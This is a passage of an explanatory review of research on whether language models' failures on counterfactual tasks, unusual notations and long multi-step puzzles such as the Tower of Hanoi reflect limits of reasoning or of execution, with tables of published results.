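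A comparison between a small model and a large one can therefore exaggerate the difference in the ability being studied. A comparison between people and models may do the same if they receive unequal help. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Andrew Lampinen re-examined a study in which people had outperformed language models on sentences with one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", for example, "are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer nouns. The people had received instructions and training, while the models had received only the sentences.

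Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, which was much less training than the people had received, and the models did better than the people. The models also handled sentences that were more deeply nested than those the people had seen. When he reanalysed the human data, he found that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

Unequal instructions are a less likely explanation for the gap on scrambled alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell showed their human participants one solved example, but they also tried a prompt for the models that included a solved example and resembled the human instructions. All three models did worse with this prompt than with the simpler one used for the main results.

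### Counting and analogies in 2026

If counting was the obstacle for GPT-4, models that can keep track of positions should do better. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* measured how far 205 models could count identical items, such as a row of the letter a. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Turning on reasoning did not change the median across 77 pairs of otherwise identical models.

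Reasoning may still help with a scrambled alphabet. Every letter is different, so a model can write "x is 1, y is 2" and refer back to it, whereas a model counting identical items can't tie a number in its notes to a particular item. The alphabet also has only 26 letters, well below the median counting limit of 50. That limit depends on the symbols, though. One model could count to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 when section signs did.

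In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' scrambled problems. Each model answered 600 problems with a step of one letter and 600 with a step of two. The percentages correct were:

| | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
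| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

In the earlier study, people had averaged 51.5% on the problems with a step of two, so four of the five models beat them. Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, but even if GPT-5.4 had scored 100% on it, its counterfactual gap would be only 0.8 points with a step of one and 2.7 with a step of two. With low reasoning effort, it scored 89.3% on the problems with a step of one.

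GPT-5.4's result shows that a scrambled alphabet is no longer a serious obstacle for every language model, but not how the model overcame it. The paper doesn't state whether the models could run code. It also used the scrambled alphabet that Hodel and West published in 2023, so the models may have seen it, and even some of the problems, in training. In 2024, Webb and colleagues checked for this by testing GPT-4, which could run code, on a second scrambled alphabet, and its accuracy barely changed. The same check would be useful for GPT-5.4.

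The weaker models' errors probably have more than one cause. GLM-5.3's accuracy halved when the step grew from one letter to two, as expected of a model that has trouble finding positions. Qwen3.8-27B's overall accuracy barely changed, but with a step of two it got only 3% of the letter-correction problems right, compared with an average of about 75% on the other five types. GPT-4 with code had got none of the correction problems right, mostly because it followed a different valid rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer, so Qwen may have lost points in the same way.

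## Does the way a problem is written change what is being tested?

Someone can write 27 + 62 in words, in the digits used for Hindi (२७ + ६२), or by hand on a worksheet that a model sees as an image. The answer is 89 each time, but a model may get it right in one form and wrong in another. Similarly, some models lost accuracy on analogies when symbols replaced letters.

The *representational format* is the notation of a question or its answer, such as numerals or number words. A model's internal encoding is the pattern of activity that stands for the number while the model works. A low score on number words doesn't reveal that encoding. A model with such a score might convert every notation into the same internal code and sometimes make mistakes when converting words, or it might have a good routine for numerals and a separate, worse one for words. Equal scores wouldn't show that a model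 uses a single code either, because two separate routines can be equally good.

### From letters to tokens

Before a model can process "strawberry", a program called a tokeniser prepares the text:

1. It cuts the word into tokens from a fixed list, for example "str", "aw" and "berry".
2. It replaces each token with an ID number from that list.
3. The model looks up the set of values that it learned for each ID during training, and computes with those.

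The ID for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two *r*'s, so the model can only have learned this from its training, for instance from texts that spell words out.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to count how often a word or a single character appeared in a paragraph. GPT-4o had five attempts at each of the shorter paragraphs. It got the word count right at least once for every paragraph, but the character count for only 15% of them. The researchers suggest that tokenisation causes the gap. Common letters also occur more often than most words, so higher counts may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got every character count right, so at least some models can overcome the difficulty.

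Tokenisers also cut up long numbers. Many build their list by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most common neighbours. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, point out that this can give 710 its own token but not 711. The tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is more regular. It has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it cuts longer numbers into threes from the left. Commas force it to group digits from the right, as people do:

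| | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| With commas | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

Without commas, tokens in the same position can have different place values. The 830 at the start of the first number counts ten-thousands, while the 118 at the start of the sum counts hundred-thousands. With commas, the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and ones. *IGC* (2025) describes the same left-to-right grouping in Llama 3.1 8B, and notes that the model needs a number's length to find the token that holds a digit counted from the right.

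### What commas did for addition

Singh and Strouse gave the models 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each after eight solved examples. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

They then tested other explanations for the improvement on GPT-3.5. Familiarity with commas, which are common in text, probably wasn't the cause, since unusual separators such as # worked about as well. The extra computation that added tokens give a model probably wasn't the cause either, since adding spaces, or separators that kept the left-to-right grouping, didn't produce the same improvement.

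The errors also suggest that the grouping affects accuracy. In a larger set of sums without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, but only 8% right when the answer was longer than both. In almost all of the failures on these longer answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

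Accuracy also recovered when the model rewrote the problem with commas before solving it, but less when it wrote only the answer with commas. So GPT-3.5 had a procedure that could add these numbers, and it could rewrite them in a form the procedure handled well, but it usually didn't rewrite them unless the examples showed it how.

This kind of misalignment can't explain GPT-4's 60-point gap in base 9. In that test, 27, 62 and 100 were each one token, whichever base the question specified.

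### The same digits, encoded differently

Tokenisation could still affect base-9 addition in another way, because when "62" is one token, the model has to recover the 6 and the 2 from its internal encoding. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested whether probes could read a number's remainder after division by various divisors from models' internal values. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, the probes for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 99.9 for remainders after division by 10 but −6.9 for division by 9.

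The remainder after division by 10 is a number's last digit in base 10, and the remainder after division by 9 is its last digit in base 9. So GPT-2's encoding of a number makes the last base-10 digit easy to read, but not the last base-9 digit, which the model would need when converting a total to base 9. This may be one way training favours the default base. But these probes read only the values the model looks up for each token, and later processing could calculate the remainder after division by 9.

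The same study also trained models to add six-digit numbers. When the tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits, the model learned an encoding from which probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When the tokeniser made most numbers a single token, the model did not learn such an encoding, even though the written digits were the same.

Tokenisation can change the computation as well. To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one step, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains, whereas a model with single-digit tokens can produce the 5 first and the other digits later. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models use single-digit tokens, while newer Llama models use tokens of up to three digits.

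No single encoding is best for everything. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared using one token per digit with using one token per number. In one comparison, using one token per number raised the multiplication score from 0.63 to 0.93 (higher is better) but lowered the addition score from 0.96 to 0.92.

### Unfamiliar digits and long names

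Changing the notation can lower accuracy even when the rules stay the same. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, rewrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other sets of digits, all in base 10. The accuracy of four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, fell by an average of about 66 to 87%, depending on the model.

Yet in a separate test the same models correctly converted 77 to 92% of numbers into ordinary digits. Naming the script didn't help with the arithmetic, but writing words such as "plus" in a language matching the script did. A list pairing each unfamiliar digit with its ordinary equivalent helped most. Evidently, the models often failed to use a conversion they could perform. The researchers didn't explicitly ask for a chain of thought, so the models may also have had too few intermediate steps to convert the numbers first.

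Reddy and colleagues also varied the punctuation of ordinary digits. Accuracy was lowest with the convention common in much of Europe and Latin America, in which 922,436.38 is written as 922.436,38. This change can alter the problem for the reader. In that convention 4.359 means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, but an American would read it as a little over four.

In logic, the names of the variables shouldn't matter at all. Malek and colleagues gave models a formula and asked them to choose its negation from four options. They named its parts with single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 characters. They report that letters were always best, but their own figures are less consistent. These are averages for six of their seven models, leaving out DeepSeek-R1, which scored an anomalous 15% on the simplest formulas with every type of name:

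| Depth of the formula | Letters | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 81% | 70% |
| 12 | 63% | 55% |

Depth is the number of levels of nesting allowed in the formula. Strange names made no difference on average at depth 4, which would be surprising if the models could do logic only with familiar names. A better explanation for the drop at greater depths is that long strings take several tokens each, and a deeper formula gives the model more chances to copy one wrongly. Malek and colleagues also mention copying errors, and report that models sometimes shortened the strings to single letters. This explanation is tentative because the samples were small and the gap narrowed slightly between depths 8 and 12.

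### Grids as text and as images

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) made a more radical change to the format. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. One rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

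The models saw the grids either as images or as text in which a number from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. They had to give the new grid and the rule. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong. In more than 90% of the cases they checked, the model's grid followed from its stated rule.

The results for OpenAI's o3 were as follows. The last column combines the published rates for right and wrong grids:

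| o3 | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.1% | 55% |
| Images | 5.6% | 30% |
| Text, with Python | 75.6% | 57% |
| Images, with Python | 29.2% | 40% |

When o3 saw the puzzles as images and couldn't use Python, it stated the intended rule for 30% of them, over five times as often as it produced the correct grid. Grading only the grids would therefore make it look almost unable to do the puzzles. It had trouble seeing how large the grids were, and Python helped by giving it image-processing tools. It also had to translate colours into numbers to write its answer, which the text version didn't require.

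The text scores had the opposite problem. With Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers were arbitrary labels, but they became possible clues when the grid was written as text.

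The comparison with people is uneven. People averaged 73% correct, but they saw only images and might have used the numbers too if they had seen the text. The researchers also could not classify the rules for 19% of people's correct answers.

In a small follow-up, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?. GPT-5.2's average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on one set of grid puzzles and from 23% to 15% on a harder set. They suggest that the model had become too dependent on the usual digits. The swap may also have changed how the tokeniser divided the grids, so part of the drop could be because the grids were harder for the model to read.

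*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) used only text grids but also examined the models' internal states. Even the best model solved all ten test grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Yet puzzles with similar operations, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced similar internal states even when the specific rules were quite different. A model can therefore encode puzzles in an orderly way and still answer them inconsistently. Finding such an encoding doesn't show that the model used it to reach its answers.

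### Is reading the problem the main difficulty?

Newer models still tend to do better with text than with images. In *TwinICL* (2026), all six models were more accurate with text, by 12 to 29 points when they had 16 examples. Misreading the images can't fully explain this gap. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 15 models answered consistently across text, images and a mixture of both, even after accounting for errors in reading text. The models in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) could transcribe a passage from an image almost perfectly, but they still used it differently from the same passage given as text.

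For multiplication, though, the format often matters much less than the size of the calculation. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same problems in several formats. They measured the size of each problem by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36 this "load" is 4 × 4 = 16, and for two four-digit numbers without zeros it is 64. The table shows the load at which each model's estimated accuracy fell to 50%:

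| | Numerals | Number words | Image of numerals | Image of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 60.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.6 |

The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so most failures occurred in the calculation. Format hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash but clearly affected Grok. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any format up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to fall only at around 360, roughly the load of two ten-digit numbers. It wrote at least ten times as much text as the other models. At least for this task, format can apparently become almost irrelevant when a strong model is able to write enough text.

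### People also find some versions harder

How a problem is written also affects how easily people solve it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon disguised this puzzle in *Why are some problems hard?* (1985). In one version, monsters pass globes of different sizes to each other, and in another, they shrink or enlarge the globes they hold. Each legal move in one version corresponds to a legal move in the other, yet the hardest versions took people up to 16 times as long, on average, as the easiest. Some rules were harder to remember and apply, and people usually finished quickly once they could plan two moves ahead.

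Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman argued in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995) that a notation affects how much of the work readers can do by looking at the page and how much they must do in their heads. In ordinary numerals, for example, a digit's position shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds. Roman numerals don't work this way. Adding XXVII and LXII is still easy, because one can gather the symbols into LXXXVIIII and then rewrite VIIII as IX to get LXXXIX, or 89. Multiplying them is much harder, even for someone who multiplies well in ordinary numerals.

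People working under a time limit would often fail a standard for reasoning that required equal accuracy across formats. A fairer standard would give the solver enough time and make clear how the two formats are connected. Someone who could still solve the problem in one format but not the other would seem to lack a general procedure, or at least a reliable way to convert problems into a form the procedure can use.

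Language models meet this standard in some cases, as GPT-3.5 did when it rewrote sums with commas. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (2026) found differences of up to 14 points between equivalent versions of geometry problems. Asking models to convert the problem first greatly improved the accuracy of the more capable ones but didn't help the weakest, so the format probably wasn't the main obstacle for those.

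Equal accuracy across versions of a problem is not enough to show competence either, because a model that guessed every time would do equally badly on all of them. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) translated logic problems into equivalent problems about graphs and about packing boxes, and concluded that consistency across versions means little unless the model can solve the problems.

Rewriting problems can also make format look more important than it is. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restated 1,064 maths, logic and coding problems in several ways without changing the correct answers. Eight models averaged 56.0% on the original wording. The average rose to 83.6% when a problem counted as solved if the model solved any version of it.

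Some of that rise comes from having more chances to succeed. For GPT-4o-mini, six attempts at the original wording raised the score from 43.7% to 54.8%, and five ordinary paraphrases raised it to 60.3%. The structured rewrites reached 76.0%, so extra attempts don't explain all of the gain. But some of them listed intermediate goals, which is part of solving the problem. When the researchers had to choose a version of each new problem without knowing which would work, average accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 63.8%.

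### Is an ability in one notation a narrower ability?

There is a good case for counting sensitivity to notation against a model. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a high test score may reflect the forms a model handles best, rather than an ability that holds across equivalent forms. People send models screenshots, handwritten homework and invoices with European punctuation. Someone who types 8302080 + 3529456 without commas needs the right answer, and a model that can find it only when the numbers are written differently doesn't help them.

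A procedure can be specific to a notation, just as "carry at ten" is specific to base 10. If a model adds long numbers correctly only when they have commas, "it can add long numbers" describes its ability too broadly. Converting a problem when told to is also less useful than recognising when to convert it. In this case, GPT-3.5 could add but could not recognise when to convert the problem, which is a real limitation.

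A model may fail a counterfactual test because it struggles with unfamiliar notation or because it has no general procedure for the altered rules. A test that changes the notation along with the rule, as base 11 does by adding the digit A, can make these two limitations hard to tell apart. Researchers could check how much the letter matters by giving the model base-10 sums in which A replaces 9. If accuracy falls as much as it does in base 11, the new base needn't be the cause of the base-11 drop. Base 9 adds no symbols, so an unfamiliar digit can't explain the drop in accuracy there.

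## Do failures on long problems show a limit of reasoning or of execution?

A model can understand an altered rule, read the notation and know a correct method, yet still fail because it makes an error in one of many steps. Problem length can therefore change a counterfactual gap even if the model's method stays the same. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of steps in base 10 and 3% in base 9, and a single error spoils the answer. The gap would be about 17 points on problems of 10 steps and 39 points on problems of 50. On problems of 200 steps it would be only 13 points, because the model would usually fail in both bases.

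The best-known dispute about long problems began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain size. Some readers took this as proof that the models don't really reason, while others blamed the design of the test.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, and that were less likely than published maths tests to be in the training data. They chose four puzzles:

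| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *N* discs to another peg | 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* stacked blocks | roughly proportional to *N* |

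"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long chains of thought, and also tested o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and one illegal move made an answer wrong.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without long chains of thought did as well as or better than the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

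Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the solution, because the algorithm leads directly to the right moves. The algorithm for Checker Jumping was a search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it still had to find the solution.

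### Did the models run out of room?

Alex Lawsen, who credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

- Models sometimes cut their answers short on purpose. In someone else's rerun of the Tower of Hanoi, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
- Some of the river crossings were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the models got zero for not finding one.
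- Models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs if they answered with a short computer program instead of a list of 32,767 moves.

Lawsen later corrected the first argument. Lawsen had assumed that models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, which would have used up 64,000 tokens at seven or eight discs, and had given the length of a move as 5 tokens while using 10 in the formulas. The models actually wrote the list once, so 64,000 tokens were enough for about 12 discs. Most models collapsed before nine discs, and Lawsen now suggests that they stopped because they misestimated how many tokens they could use.

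Apple's revised paper contains good evidence that the models didn't simply stop early, which would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 (one passage puts it nearer 50). With ten discs, it came at around move 100 of 1,023. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs, which might not have fitted into the token limit.

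Their reply about the river crossings is less satisfactory. They dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that the best boat size becomes four, which changes the puzzle's structure. They didn't say that the puzzles were unsolvable as set. They fairly point out, though, that most models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted only solvable river-crossing puzzles, ten times each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That solution takes 197 crossings but is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating nearly identical moves. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which has a much shorter solution but very few valid routes. In this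 puzzle, finding a plan was harder for the model than carrying out a long one.

### How small errors add up

If a model makes an error on 2.5% of moves, its chance of finishing *n* moves without one is 0.975<sup>*n*</sup>. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success:

| Discs | Moves | Success with 2.5% errors | Success with 0.1% errors |
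|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 68% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 46% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 0.16% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | almost 0 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% |

Either column would look like a collapse if plotted against the number of discs, although the model never changed its procedure. With a 2.5% chance of error per move, the first error would come at move 40 on average (1 ÷ 0.025). Apple's finding that errors came early is therefore strong evidence against the explanation that the models ran out of room, but not against the explanation that small errors accumulated.

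Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found sharp drops in accuracy. They took the abrupt drops as a sign of fragile shortcuts because they predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were genuinely reasoning. This interpretation leaves out compounding errors, even though their paper gives the formula for them and notes that it produces a sharp collapse.

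Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out randomness in how a model picks each token as a source of error. With this randomness switched off, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight discs, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with randomness on. This doesn't rule out compounding errors, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness. The test also had only one starting position for each number of discs, so a model with no randomness should give the same answer every time and score either 0 or 100% at each size.

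A constant error rate per move doesn't fit Apple's results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it succeeded 98% of the time and kept the same error rate per move, it would solve the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 85% of the time.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different way for errors to build up. A model repeatedly has to pick out the few relevant tokens in a long text. In their account, it does this slightly inaccurately, the inaccuracies accumulate, and it writes a wrong token once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable quantities: *r*, a measure of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which an answer can go wrong. When *q* is 2, the chance of completing a task of length *c* is

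1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>

This curve stays close to 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly. If *r* is set to give 98% success over 31 moves, success over 255 moves is about 6%. A model could therefore score near 100% with five discs and near zero with eight, as in Apple's results, without changing its procedure.

The formula fitted most of the results from 200,000 prompts, covering eight tasks and three models. In the Tower of Hanoi task, the models had to give the first *c* moves of a ten-disc puzzle. The researchers numbered the discs randomly so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. They also gave the models a rule for finding which disc to move from the position of the rightmost 1 in the move's binary number. Move 40 is 101000 in binary, and its rightmost 1 is fourth from the right, so it moves the fourth-smallest disc. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists, but it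 followed the curve the formula predicted. Other causes could produce a similar curve, so a good fit doesn't prove that the proposed cause is right.

### What would a real collapse look like?

If a model changes its procedure on longer problems, its error rate per move should change too, counting only moves up to and including the first mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest eight-disc solution begins with 31 moves that transfer the five smallest discs to another peg. These moves are the same as the five-disc solution, except that two pegs swap roles. A model that used the same procedure for both puzzles should do about equally well on these 31 moves.

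In Apple's figures, the models seem to have made more errors per move on larger puzzles. If errors on the eight-disc puzzle were equally likely at every move and the first came at move 40 on average, 54% of attempts would have gone wrong within 31 moves. Yet Claude almost always solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves. This would suggest that the size of the puzzle affected the model from the start, perhaps because it worked through each move less carefully when it expected a long answer. The shorter chains of thought on large puzzles fit this explanation. But the published positions of the errors are too approximate to settle the matter, and a model that works less carefully may still have a general procedure.

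Accuracy that changes erratically with length is another possible sign. Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy didn't fall smoothly as the numbers got longer. They suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one digit-by-digit method, its accuracy fitted the formula.

Shojaee and colleagues point to a similar irregularity in the Tower of Hanoi, where models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten. Single attempts can easily differ this much by chance. With a constant error rate of 2.5% per move, 28% of attempts would get past move 50 and 8% would get past move 100. A large difference between averages over many attempts would be better evidence that the irregularity is not due to chance.

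The river crossings are the strongest evidence for a limit of planning. Models typically made their first error around the fourth of 11 moves. With a 2.5% error rate per move, they would have completed all 11 about 76% of the time. Small slips can't explain such early and frequent failure unless each crossing was much harder to get right than a move in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of the larger crossings in training, which may also have contributed to the failures.

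### Is a program as good as a list of moves?

Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" when several models wrote a program for 15 discs, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The comment doesn't give the number of trials, but Lawsen acknowledges there were too few for a reliable statistical result.

A correct program works for any number of discs, so a model that writes one has produced a general method for finding the moves, even if it fails to list them. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook programming exercise, and the usual solution is only a few lines long. A model could write it from memory, much as a student might recite a formula without being able to use it. Shojaee and colleagues make this point when they explain why they didn't allow models to use programming tools.

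Lawsen tested only the standard puzzle, and a counterfactual version would be more informative. Researchers could ask for a program that starts from a random legal arrangement of discs, or add an unusual rule about which pegs a disc may move between. If the models' programs still worked, recall would be a less likely explanation for their success.

### One move at a time

Another way to separate planning from execution is to break a long answer into short pieces. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more discs, so the length of a single answer wasn't the only obstacle. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four discs. They often made legal moves that shifted discs back and forth without making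 progress.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make each move through software that tracked the discs and blocked illegal moves. The models collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often returned to earlier positions. Forgetting where the discs were therefore can't explain the loops, which look more like a failure to find a plan or stick to it. But the study ran each condition only once, and each prompt included all the previous moves, which may have encouraged repetition.

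*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result from a similar set-up. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long chains of thought, solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the researchers gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead, discarding any response that was too long or badly formatted.

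Voting makes rare errors much rarer. If each response is right with probability *p*, and the wrong ones all agree with each other, an answer that is *k* votes ahead is right with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

If errors on repeated attempts at the same move are independent, then with *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, about one decision in a billion would be wrong, and all million moves would be right about 99.9% of the time.

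Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for single moves hardly changed as they added discs, so larger puzzles evidently don't contain harder moves, at least for a model given the strategy. GPT-4.1-mini also had to write out the new position after each move. But the researchers supplied the plan, and their software split the task into single moves and counted the votes, so the result doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzle alone.

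The same approach works less well for Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a strategy that leads directly to the solution and found that errors were concentrated on a few hard moves. On the larger puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got some of these moves wrong more than half the time, so voting tended to select a wrong answer. The models usually chose the right move but wrote out the new position incorrectly. On two of its hardest moves, for example, o4-mini typically left one checker out of a long row of identical red ones.

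The difficulty of tracking identical checkers is probably an auxiliary demand, like the difficulty of counting identical items that can affect other tests. The discs in the Tower of Hanoi are numbered differently, which makes them easier to track. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but leave this for future work. They raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers on each side from 0% to 76% by asking for eight moves at a time and combining the overlapping predictions. The model could therefore get past moves that it had failed on in isolation.

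### Why written steps matter

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from many tokens at once, but it needs the previous layer's output. A model that answers immediately can therefore do only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use all its layers again for the next steps. Without written steps, a model may fail a long problem even if it has learned how to do every part of it.

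Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much difference this makes. They gave models a list in which each word stood for a number, then a series of words whose numbers the model had to add up. The plan and all the necessary facts were in the prompt, so only execution was left. When they had to answer directly, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably handle more than six words at once. With long chains of thought, the maximum number of words at 80% accuracy was:

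| Model | Words added in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Sinha and colleagues note that a transformer could in theory add many of these numbers in parallel. The low scores for direct answers therefore reflect both what the models had learned to do and the limit on how many steps they can perform in sequence.

In another experiment, the models received one word at a time and gave a running total. Their accuracy on each new word fell as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted false totals into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more errors later. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer did not.

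### Long tasks in 2026

A small improvement in the reliability of each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes. Sinha and colleagues show that a model with a constant accuracy of *p* per step has an even chance of finishing about ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A newer model may therefore solve much longer problems than an older one because it makes fewer errors per step, without having a more general procedure.

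The strongest models of late 2026 still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. Fable 5.1's score fell sharply at around five steps, but more gradually with Anthropic's tool, Claude Code.

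The same model can look more or less capable on long tasks depending on the software around it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists how to separate the model's contribution from the software's as an unsolved problem. The survey also treats it as an open question whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale at all.

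## Is the model unable to reason, or pulled back to what it knows?

A model with a sound method, a familiar notation and plenty of space to write out its steps can still answer 89 when asked for 27 + 62 in base 9, because it has learned the base-10 sum so well. Millière and Rathkopf compare such interference to a bilingual child doing badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way.

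A model has a different problem if it lacks a procedure for base 9, or if it has rarely been trained on altered conditions and never learned how to handle them. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes models' trouble with counterfactual questions to this lack of practice, because their training covers mostly questions about the world as it is.

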